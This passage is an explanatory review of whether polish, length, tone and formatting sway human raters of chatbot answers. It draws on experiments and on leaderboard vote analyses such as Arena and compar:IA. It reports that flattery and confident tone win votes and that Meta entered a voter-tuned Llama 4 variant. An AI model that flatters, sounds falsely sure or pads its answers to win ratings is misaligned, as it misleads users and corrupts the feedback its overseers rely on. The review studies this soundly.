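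The evidence is much better for repetition. Psychologists usually attribute its effect to familiar statements being easier to process. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Seeing a statement before made it seem truer by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), after correcting for the shortage of small studies that found little or no effect. At that size, the average repeated statement seems truer than about 64% of new ones.

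But repetition may do more than make reading easier. Ye and colleagues discuss a rival theory that it strengthens the links between a statement's ideas, making the statement more coherent in memory. Polishing an answer would not do this for someone reading it for the first time. A polished answer might still benefit if it states its main claim in a heading, explains it in a list and repeats it in bold at the end. This is a conjecture, because the usual experiment shows people separate statements and asks about them later.

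Ye and colleagues also note that the effect can reverse when people learn to associate easy processing with falsehood. This suggests that fluency and learned inference overlap, since people learn from experience what a feeling of ease indicates, as they do with other clues.

People can disregard appearance when they have other clues. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people relied entirely on whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Decorative pictures had no effect, although the researchers had expected them to make the statements easier to process. Raters who don't know which chatbot wrote which answer lack this information about the source, so presentation could influence them more, although the experiment did not test this.

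Fluency may also make advice seem more practical. The literature review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes work by Song and Schwarz in which people read exercise instructions or recipes in a clear or unclear font. People who read the unclear font thought the task would take more time and skill, and they were less willing to do it. This is the closest equivalent of apparent usability for a written answer. The font can't change how long a recipe takes to cook, so at least some of the credit people gave the clear version was undeserved.

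### Where polish may matter more than on an interface

With both chatbot answers and interfaces, people see the presentation immediately but have to work to judge the quality. They usually do that work for an interface by using it, which corrected the first impressions of the students in the experiment by Thielsch et al. Many raters never use the answers they judge. They read a recipe without cooking it, or advice about a tenancy agreement without acting on it.

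Even acting on an answer may not expose a factual error, as with the false account of the Moon's phases. Raters would need to find out which polished answers were wrong to discover that the old rates of 80% and 40% no longer hold, and they can't find this out from errors that never cause trouble.

Polish is also a weaker sign of effort in a chatbot's answer than in an interface. An attractive interface usually takes a designer time, and Crolic and colleagues discuss the idea that consumers treat good design as a sign of a company's effort. A chatbot can add headings and bold type to a made-up answer as easily as to a correct one.

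### Where polish may matter less

Formatting deserves some of the credit that raters give it, because it helps them read. Schrepp and colleagues argue that visual clarity, meaning an orderly and uncluttered layout, makes an interface both more attractive and easier to use. In their second study, 168 students at a vocational school each booked a holiday on one of four versions of a website. The correlation between beauty and usability ratings was 0.68, and it fell to 0.30 after the researchers controlled for clarity ratings. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because a halo that raised all three ratings would also have produced a drop.

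Schrepp and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the clarity themselves, by altering alignment, grouping and the number of elements. The clear version scored 82.6 out of 100 for usability, against 63.1 for the cluttered one, and also scored higher for beauty. The students may have been right that the clear version was more usable, but the study compared only their ratings, not how long they took.

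Headings and lists can do the same for an answer, and they may also help raters catch mistakes. In the formatted answer about the Moon, the list puts new moon, half moon and full moon next to one another, so a reader who remembers that a lunar eclipse happens at full moon has a good chance of noticing the mistake. The same mistake could be harder to spot in the middle of a long paragraph.

Fluent prose is part of what makes an answer useful, unlike the paint on a can opener. Someone who asks for an explanation wants one they can follow, so a rater who prefers the better-written of two accurate explanations has made no mistake.

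Raters can also check an answer or draw on what they know. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 194,438 people in 40 countries, who rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. That is about three times the effect of repetition. The comparison is rough because the studies used different materials. A fabricated news story may also be much easier to recognise than one wrong figure in a competent answer. Still, the comparison suggests that content usually influences judgement considerably more than ease of reading does.

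Knowledge may also limit the influence of fluency. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) describes new experiments that favour a model in which knowledge takes precedence, contrary to an earlier theory that fluency can override what people know. If that is right, polish should mislead raters mainly on questions they can't answer themselves, which are also the questions people have most reason to ask a chatbot.

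Finally, the two answers in a comparison are often about equally polished. Suppose both come from the chatbot that polishes 90% of its answers, and that it polishes each one independently of the other. Then only 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) contain one polished and one plain answer. In the other 82%, a rater who over-credits polish makes the same error about both answers, so the error doesn't affect the choice between them.

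This limits distortion in the labels more than in the reward model, which learns how much to reward polish from the 18% of pairs in which polish differs. If raters strongly favour the more polished answer in those pairs, the reward model can learn a strong preference for polish. Having fewer such pairs makes its estimate of the raters' preference less precise, but not systematically smaller.

### When the answer is itself an interface

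Some chatbots can build a working web page or app on request. Raters who compare two generated booking pages and say which is easier to use are doing what participants in the interface experiments did, so those results apply directly. The doubts about those results also apply, including that Tuch and colleagues found no effect of looks in their online shop. It should also matter whether raters see only screenshots or can click through a booking and discover that the calendar doesn't work.

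Using a page won't reveal every fault, though. A generated mortgage calculator can be attractive, easy to use and wrong about the monthly repayments. People in the experiments by Crolic and colleagues guessed a laptop's memory and a kettle's temperature settings from how the products looked, and raters might guess a calculator's accuracy in the same way. To find the error, they would have to enter a loan whose repayments they already knew.

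## Experiments with people judging chatbot answers

Researchers can ask people which chatbot answer they prefer, how accurate they think each one is, or where its errors are. The two main early experiments, both from 2023, used models that are weak by today's standards. They varied tone, grammar and length rather than headings or lists. None of the later experiments described here repeats either design with a current model, though several study the same questions in other ways.

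### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues began with 900 answers, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each answer for ten kinds of error, and a different group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The scoring group wasn't asked to check facts and may have missed the errors, so the smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean that people care little about facts.

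The crowdworkers also saw some answers to a different question. They rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. This looks like a halo effect on judged accuracy, but it came from a bad first impression of the content rather than a good one of the style.

To test the effect of tone, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer assertively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", or to sound uncertain. They also tried instructions to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers for errors, and the researchers checked 300 themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true rates. The table gives the percentage of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals.

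| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in the assertive answers about twice as often as in the uncertain ones, whereas the crowdworkers reported them less than a third as often in the assertive answers as in the uncertain ones. Greater accuracy therefore can't explain why crowdworkers trusted the assertive answers. The researchers' percentages are rough, because each rests on about 60 answers, and they concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. But even with a generous allowance for these limitations, the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in the assertive answers.

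This is good evidence that a confident tone misleads people about accuracy, but tone is different from polish. The instructions about language come closer to testing polish. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in the complex answers as in the simple ones, although the researchers had suspected that complex language would make an answer seem more accurate.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports later experiments that support the result on tone and add one on length. The researchers varied how certain a model's explanation sounded and how long it was. People were least confident in an answer when the explanation included "I am not sure" and most confident when it sounded sure. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the extra confidence was undeserved unless they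 had been too doubtful to begin with.

### Grammar and wording

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, asked whether people mind bad English more than false claims. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, and edited the results by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. Some answers were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and some were correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling a tie. Twenty "experts", so called because they had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country rather than knowledge of the subject, judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

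Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and are equivalent to Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale:

expected score of A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and a tie counts as half a win. The table shows five of the 12 kinds of answer.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
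| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The paper is best known for finding that people rated answers with factual errors above short or ungrammatical ones. Crowdworkers did this, but by small margins. Against an answer with major errors, an ungrammatical but correct answer had an expected score of 0.49, and a short correct one 0.42. Experts rated short or ungrammatical answers above those with major errors, and the ungrammatical answer's expected score was 0.78. They rated answers with a single minor error, such as an invented name or a wrong number, 29 points above ungrammatical ones, but this gap means little because each expert rating is based on only about 33 comparisons.

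Some of the major errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to cope with stress. But when crowdworkers compared correct answers with answers containing major errors, the correct ones had an expected score of only 0.59, compared with 0.83 among experts. Careless clicking probably explains much of this, since random choices pull all ratings towards the same value. But it wouldn't by itself give badly wrong answers the same rating as ungrammatical ones, so the crowdworkers seem to have given grammar more weight relative to facts than the experts did.

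In a further round, people judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which comes closer to testing whether polish earns undeserved credit. Crowdworkers gave the ordinary correct answers an accuracy rating of 1056 and the ungrammatical ones 1015, although neither contained factual errors. These ratings give the well-written answer an expected score of 0.56 against the ungrammatical one. The experts' gap was larger (1180 against 1076) but less certain. So fluent prose may slightly raise judged accuracy. However, GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch, so their content was not matched, and the ungrammatical answers sometimes gave different advice.

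Readers with subject knowledge may also give credit for good wording. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with a background in machine learning read three versions of research paper abstracts: the original, the original edited by the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and the same model's own summary of the full paper. They rated the edited abstracts best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness. The trust score included agreement with the statement "Based on the abstract, I trust the research", even though the research was the same in every version.

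That looks like credit for wording alone, but the editing may have changed more than the wording. The model had instructions to write 150 to 200 words and state the main conclusions, so it may have added emphasis or dropped qualifications. Readers also gave the lowest ratings to the abstracts the model wrote by itself, which suggests that a language model's smooth style isn't enough to win trust.

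Persuasive wording doesn't always distort judgement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made decisions about two datasets under four explanation conditions. The researchers found no evidence that the kind of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

### Formatting on its own

In the most direct test of formatting, a tiny one in *Judging the Judges*, two people favoured markdown over plain prose in 34 of 60 verdicts (57%). One chose the formatted answer 19 times out of 30 and the other 15 times. One of the two was Soumik, the study's author. They saw pairs of answers with the same content, with the markdown displayed as headings, bullets and bold type, and chose which answer they would prefer to read and use. Soumik excluded a third person's verdicts because that person had chosen the first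 answer all 30 times.

If people had no preference at all, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. Treating the 60 verdicts as independent, the standard error is

√(0.57 × 0.43/60) ≈ 0.064

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 69%. At the bottom of that range, people slightly prefer plain prose. At the top, they choose formatting more than twice as often as plain prose, which would be more than enough for a reward model to learn from. The result therefore rules out neither indifference nor a moderate preference. It would take about 400 independent verdicts to distinguish a true rate of 57% reliably from 50%.

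Even this interval is too narrow for a conclusion about raters in general, because it describes only how these two annotators would judge more pairs of the same kind. Generalising to other raters requires treating the annotators as a sample. With only two, at 63% and 50%, the standard calculation gives an interval that covers the whole range from 0 to 100%. The two agreed on only 53% of pairs, about what one would expect if they had chosen independently.

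The test suggests that people don't favour formatting overwhelmingly, whereas most of the study's LLM judges did on the same pairs. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that an instruction to use bullet points did not help predict which answer crowdworkers preferred. But Soumik asked only about preference, so the result doesn't show whether formatting affects how correct people judge an answer to be.

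An average can also hide differences between people. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, ten people used sliders to adjust nine features of a chatbot's style, including presentation, until they liked the answers. The features they favoured appeared to vary with their personality and their trust in chatbots. Some of these patterns are probably accidental, because there were only ten people and 54 combinations of trait and feature to examine. Still, if some raters like lists and others dislike them, formatting can affect individual choices even when the average is close to 50%.

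### Structured reasoning and the errors people catch

People may like a format that makes errors harder to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with six ways of setting out a model's reasoning. In a plain chain of thought, the model works through the problem step by step. In Plan-and-Solve, it states a plan and then carries it out. In Least-to-Most, it breaks the problem into smaller ones and solves them in order.

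GPT-5 solved 27 problems in all six formats, and the researchers kept only problems for which every format led to the right answer. They inserted a single error into some of the solutions. Each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and said which step was wrong, if any.

Participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain chains of thought but only 57.1% of the time in Plan-and-Solve. They also raised false alarms about correct solutions more often with Plan-and-Solve (19.2%) than with plain chains (7.7%). Yet 13 people chose Plan-and-Solve as their favourite format overall, while 11 chose the plain chain. Sixteen said Plan-and-Solve made them most confident in a decision, and only four said the plain chain did.

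The researchers describe this as a mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them. The two-vote difference in overall preference is too small to support that, but the answers about confidence do support it. The gap in finding errors is probably real, even though each person judged each format only once and the percentages for errors found are therefore based on roughly 20 judgements each. The gap in false alarms could easily be chance.

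It is less clear that structure was the cause. Participants found 90.5% of errors in the Least-to-Most format, which is also highly structured. They found only 60% when the model gave its answer without laying out its reasoning, so the simplest format wasn't the best either. The formats also differed in wording, length and level of detail, because GPT-5 wrote each solution separately. Participants may have missed errors because a plan gave them more text to search. This is still some of the best evidence that presentation can affect whether people catch a mistake, and that they may not notice the effect.

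### Trust in answers with sources

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, studied answers that a system assembled from search results. They paired a better answer with a weaker one for each of 30 questions and asked 21 crowdworkers which they trusted more. The better answers drew on relevant passages and covered the question broadly. The weaker ones covered only one aspect, or came from the model's memory without sources.

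Crowdworkers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons. The scale let them trust both answers equally, so the other 216 may include ties as well as mistakes. After the researchers added notes explaining how well each answer was supported or how much it covered, the count rose from 84 to 165.

Some people said they trusted the weaker answer because it was clearer, more practical or had specific examples. This is consistent with presentation earning undeserved trust, but Łajewska and Balog did not vary clarity, and people often can't explain their own choices accurately. Clear or practical advice may also be better advice. The researchers also did not define the weaker answers as false. An answer from a model's memory can be correct, and someone who recognises this has good reason to trust it. Six of the workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the totals mostly reflect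 the habits of a few people.

### Crossing correctness with polish

To separate these explanations, an experimenter would write four answers to each question: correct and plain, correct and polished, wrong and plain, and wrong and polished. For the question about the Moon's phases, the correct account and the shadow theory would each appear once as a paragraph and once with a heading and a list, with the wording kept as similar as possible. Each rater would see only one of the four answers and say whether it was correct.

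Suppose that raters accept the plain correct answer 70% of the time and the plain wrong one 40% of the time. Formatting might then do any of these things:

- It raises both figures by ten points. Raters give formatted answers more credit whatever they say, but remain about equally good at telling right from wrong.
- It raises only the figure for the correct answer. Formatting has helped raters recognise a good answer.
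- It raises only the figure for the wrong answer. Formatting has misled raters, and they can no longer tell the two apart as well.

An experiment can't distinguish the first outcome from the second if it includes only correct answers, or from the third if it includes only wrong ones.

To test whether the error affects preference labels, the experimenter would also show answers in pairs. Raters might choose the correct answer 75% of the time when both are plain, but 65% of the time when the wrong one has a heading and a list. Formatting would then have made ten more labels in every hundred wrong. The sample would have to be fairly large, because detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in acceptance of wrong answers requires about 390 independent judgements of each version, and detecting a rise from 40% to 45% requires about 1,500.

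No study described here does all of this for formatting. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* comes closest in design. People rated the credibility of the same true and false health texts, presented as a conversation with a language model, an online article or a forum discussion. They rated true texts as more credible than false ones in every format. Overall credibility did not differ significantly between the conversation with a language model and the article, but people rated false texts as more credible in the conversation.

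Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. In two preregistered experiments, people judged accurate or partly inaccurate information that appeared to come from a text chatbot, a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia. They rated it as more credible when it was presented as conversation.

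Both studies show that presentation can affect whether people believe false information, but not that polish does. They may even be slight evidence against it. An article or encyclopedia entry usually has a more formal layout than a conversation, so if formal layout made false claims convincing, the articles and entries should have convinced people more than the conversations did. Chats and articles also suggest different sources, and a conversation may feel more personal.

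Wu and Aji compared long and short versions of both correct and wrong answers. Among crowdworkers, the longer version gained 121 points when the answer was correct and 88 when it had several major errors. Among experts, the gains were 133 and 60. Length helped wrong answers too, but not more than it helped correct ones. The study measured preference, and a longer correct answer may deserve to win because it says more.

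The table compares how close five studies come to the full design.

| Study | Presentation varied | Right and wrong versions | Content matched across styles | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Tone, complexity | Errors arose naturally | No | Errors |
| Wu and Aji | Grammar, length | Yes, but not for grammar | No | Preference, then accuracy |
| *Judging the Judges* | Markdown | No | Yes | Preference |
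| Lim and colleagues | Structure of reasoning | Yes | Same problem and final answer only | Errors, trust, preference |
| *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* | Chat, article or forum | Yes | Yes | Credibility |

The choice of questions matters as much as the design. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions chosen because fewer than half of pilot participants had answered them correctly. When the model gave neither sources nor an explanation, participants agreed with its wrong answers 78.2% of the time and with its right answers 67.2% of the time. The wrong answers were simply more plausible, so an experimenter who had polished only those answers could easily have attributed the higher agreement to the polish.

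People can also find it hard to tell right from wrong on less tricky material. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, shown with various indicators of the system's confidence. Correct answers averaged 3.77 for perceived accuracy and incorrect ones 3.62, a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. This is far below the 1.12 that Pfänder and Altay found between true and false news. The earlier comparison between news and the effects of fluency may therefore have been too reassuring, because when correctness affects perceived accuracy so little, even a small effect of polish could matter as much as correctness does.

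### Expertise, time and the chance to check

Expertise seems to help with factual errors. Wu and Aji's experts penalised major errors much more than the crowdworkers did, and agreement between the two groups was only 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance. But the experts had no special knowledge of the topics, which were chosen to require none, so their advantage may have come from care rather than knowledge. Akpinar and colleagues' readers knew their field but still trusted edited abstracts more. They could not check the research from an abstract, and expertise may be of limited use in that situation.

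Many raters work quickly. Hosking and colleagues paid their error-checkers £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. This implies that the typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for several kinds of error in each pair. The researchers told them to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but the workers hardly had time for more than a search or two.

Giving raters more time may not be enough to prevent errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, with various kinds of help. The correlation between the time they took and their accuracy was only 0.099, and it was −0.54 among those who saw only a language model's explanation. People probably took longer when they were struggling, so this doesn't show that thinking longer made them less accurate. But on average they were more than 60% confident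 even when they were wrong, so many would have seen no reason to slow down. Researchers would have to assign different time limits at random to find out how time affects accuracy.

Fatigue and difficulty may have a similar effect. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds, and reported that the raters relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so either change could be responsible.

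Looking for errors also changes raters' overall judgement. The overall scores given by Hosking and colleagues' error-checkers matched the errors they had marked more closely than did the scores of people who had not been looking for errors. This suggests that asking raters about accuracy before asking for a preference could make the resulting labels depend more on accuracy.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to find the right answer after the chatbot had given a wrong one. This is only a correlation, and the same trust helped them when the chatbot was right. A general warning to distrust chatbots could therefore do about as much harm as good, unless it leads people to check the answers.

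Giving people something to check answers against appears to help them tell true from false, which longer explanations had failed to do. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed people true and false statements from a data-analysis chatbot, with citations, with computer code or with neither. Compared with neither, citations made true statements seem more accurate and false ones less accurate. Code did the same, but was less effective at exposing false statements. Citations only help if people follow them, though, and the crowdworkers in Anthropic's early data who preferred answers with dead web addresses evidently did not.

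## What votes on public chatbot leaderboards show

Public voting sites hold far more human choices than any of these experiments. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site names the chatbots only after the vote. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) puts the total at more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025. But the answers were not matched for content and usually differ in substance as well as style, so analysts have to estimate how much style influenced the votes.

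### How Arena adjusts its ranking for style

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to give each chatbot a single rating that covers all its answers. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group then running the site, added style to the formula. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* amounts to this:

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here rA and rB are the two chatbots' ratings. The four z terms compare the answers' length and their numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. Each γ is a style coefficient, the regression's weight for one feature. If a chatbot beats a rival more often when it writes the longer answer, the coefficient for length goes up. Any advantage it has regardless of style stays in its rating.

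One unit of z represents a relative difference between two answers, so it doesn't equal a fixed number of headings or words. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the answers by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then "normalized" the result, which *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as standardising it across all the votes. One unit is thus one standard deviation of the relative difference. LMSYS didn't report the size of that standard deviation, but if it were a third, an answer with twice as many tokens as its rival would be one unit longer.

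The coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally rated chatbots, an answer that is one unit longer but otherwise the same in style should win 1/(1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%, of the time. If the answers are the same length, one that is a unit ahead only on lists should win about 51% of the time, and one that is a unit ahead on lists, headings and bold should win about 52%.

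When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists, 0.044 for headings and 0.056 for bold, which together give a predicted win rate of about 55%. Longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so without a control for length, the formatting coefficients include some of the advantage of longer answers. Neither set of figures shows how votes would change if someone added bullet points to an answer and changed nothing else.

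The win rates also depend on the Bradley–Terry formula being accurate for similar answers, and it may not be. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. If the same held for answers that differ only in length, the 56% would be about 58%.

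Small coefficients rearranged the ranking because many chatbots had nearly equal scores (five shared sixth place). After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first. Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

### Tone and emojis

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression. They used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient (0.238). The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, so voters showed no sign of rewarding them once the regression controlled for the other variables.

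Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure doesn't account for which chatbots wrote them. In the regression, the coefficients were only 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. Caoui found that newer chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta tended to be more upbeat, so very positive answers may have won partly because better chatbots wrote them. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to requests such as "Roast me", where an insult is the right answer.

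Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggested that an assertive tone hides errors, but it is less clear whether voters prefer that tone. In Caoui's analysis of Arena votes, neutral answers did clearly better than tentative ones and slightly better than assertive ones.

### Coefficients from newer votes

Huang and colleagues report recent coefficients using Arena's method. In autumn 2026 they had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the chatbots at a conference and online. The agents then trained their chatbots further, and people voted again.

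| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The RSI Arena figures come from two rounds of only 795 and 1,096 votes, and most are too imprecise to distinguish from Arena's. Lists are the only feature whose 95% confidence interval lies above Arena's 2024 figure in both rounds (0.118 to 0.485, then 0.065 to 0.366). The estimates for lists correspond to win rates of about 57% and 56%. The interval for bold lies above Arena's figure only in the first round.

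At least some of these voters paid attention. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the person had had enough time to read both answers, and in the first round voters passed 100 of 102 checks where one answer was off-topic. Spotting an off-topic answer takes much less attention than spotting a factual error, though. The chatbots were also unusually uneven. One gave answers with a median length of just 61 tokens in the first round, and voters who preferred a longer rival may have been right to want more information.

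A much larger set of votes comes from compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe it as a non-commercial service that publishes its data. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 of its votes, leaving out ties. They measured the plain difference between two answers rather than the relative one, so their coefficients can't be compared directly with Arena's.

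Bold text had the strongest association with winning of any kind of formatting. A one-standard-deviation difference in bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when it was the only style feature in the regression, 19% when other formatting was included, and 11% when length and wording were included too. The 11% increase corresponds to a win rate of just under 53% between equally rated chatbots. The association for lists shrank from 17% to a statistically insignificant 2%. On Arena, the coefficient for lists was slightly larger than the one for bold, so the order of these small effects is not very reliable.

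Varied vocabulary raised an answer's odds of winning by 17%, more than bold text did. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50, and readers can notice it only by reading the answer. It may reflect specific content rather than elegant prose, because an answer full of precise terms also repeats words less often.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. It raised the odds of winning by 16% when people voted after one question but by only 3% when they voted after more than one, while the association between varied vocabulary and winning barely changed. This resembles the interface experiments in which first impressions lost their influence with use. But people chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or tastes from the start.

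### Two sites run by data companies

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) interrupts people during ordinary chats and asks them to compare two replies. A reply 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Adjusting the ranking for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th. Scale AI reports that voters also preferred richer formatting. It gives no coefficient for this preference, but the ranking offers a hint of its size. OpenAI's o3 often replied in plain text, which the site displayed unchanged, and adjusting for formatting alone moved it from 9th to 5th.

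Voters on this site also preferred replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought. The slower chatbots may also have been better in ways the regression didn't account for.

The recruitment company Prolific got a different result for length in *The State of HUMAINE*. People from Britain and the United States talked to two chatbots, compared them on four qualities and then chose an overall winner. Across some 50,000 votes up to June 2026, a chatbot's odds of winning were 4% lower for each standard deviation of added verbosity. Flattery raised the odds by 12%, even after Prolific adjusted for which chatbots were generally better. Overconfident answers did slightly better than answers whose confidence matched the evidence.

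The findings on length may conflict less than they appear to. Prolific used a language model to score surface features, and its verbosity score may capture padding rather than word count. A long answer full of useful detail could then score as less verbose than a short, rambling one. Prolific's raters also rated several qualities before choosing a winner, which may have led them to give length less weight.

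Using everything it measured, including length, structure, flattery and a language model's rating of quality, Prolific could predict only about 66% of choices, compared with 50% by guessing. Unmeasured style may explain some of the remaining third, but so may how well the advice fitted the person's situation, and some people might choose differently on another day. Prolific has not yet asked the same people to repeat their comparisons.

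Prolific also found that one factor accounted for 65% of the variation in people's ratings of the different qualities, and calls this a halo effect. That is plausible, but a chatbot that really is better at everything would produce the same pattern. The match between 65% and 66% is probably a coincidence, though Prolific thinks it probably isn't. The first figure is a share of variance, while the second is a rate of correct predictions, which would be 50% by guessing.

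Most of these operators have a stake in the answer. Prolific sells access to human participants and Arena sells evaluations, as Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* describes. Prolific's conclusion that ordinary people have "more taste than the field assumes" is good for its business, and the language model that decided which answers had substance may itself favor polished ones. Arena became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million, so it needs customers to believe that votes measure more than presentation. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announces a service that ranks chatbots using reward models built on its users' votes. Those models would reproduce any bias the voters share, unless Arena removes it. Scale AI sells training data, but promises never to give outsiders the votes behind its ranking and to hold back similar data until it is 60 days old. Arena releases part of its data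 and compar:IA releases most of its own, so outsiders can check at least some of their results.

### Intelligence and everything else

Caoui used Arena votes to estimate how much of chatbots' growing appeal came from better abilities. In this model, an answer's value to a user has two main parts. One depends on the answer's style, including formatting, tone, length and reading difficulty. The other depends on the chatbot's abilities, which Caoui measured mainly by scores on standard tests. A further term covers whatever else makes a chatbot popular.

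Between July 2024 and July 2025, the estimated benefit to the average user grew by between 38% and 54%, depending on whether people switch freely between chatbots or stick to one company. Greater intelligence accounted for 61% of the growth overall, 71% for coding, and only a little over half for practical guidance. Between the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025, the average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens, and the number of bold passages in it rose from about 6 to 18.

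The other 39% can include deserved credit, because Caoui counts length as style while acknowledging that longer answers are often more complete. The 61% isn't all earned, because Caoui estimates the benefit from votes. If a more capable chatbot's answer persuades someone of something false, their vote still counts as a benefit to them.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that differed from the one it had released to the public. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and tightened its rules. It now limits the leaderboard to generally available models (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

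Style seems to have been part of the customised model's appeal. It dropped in the ranking when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style, tone and emojis. Among the nine Meta models in Caoui's data, it had the most consistently positive tone and the simplest vocabulary. Yet voters still preferred it to the public version after Caoui adjusted for these features. Either it was better in other ways, or voters liked aspects of its style that nobody had measured.

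The case shows that a developer tried to please voters and produced a model with a distinctive style, but not that voters mistook that style for accuracy. Someone could look for evidence of that mistake by checking the facts in both answers in the published contests, at least where the question has a right answer.

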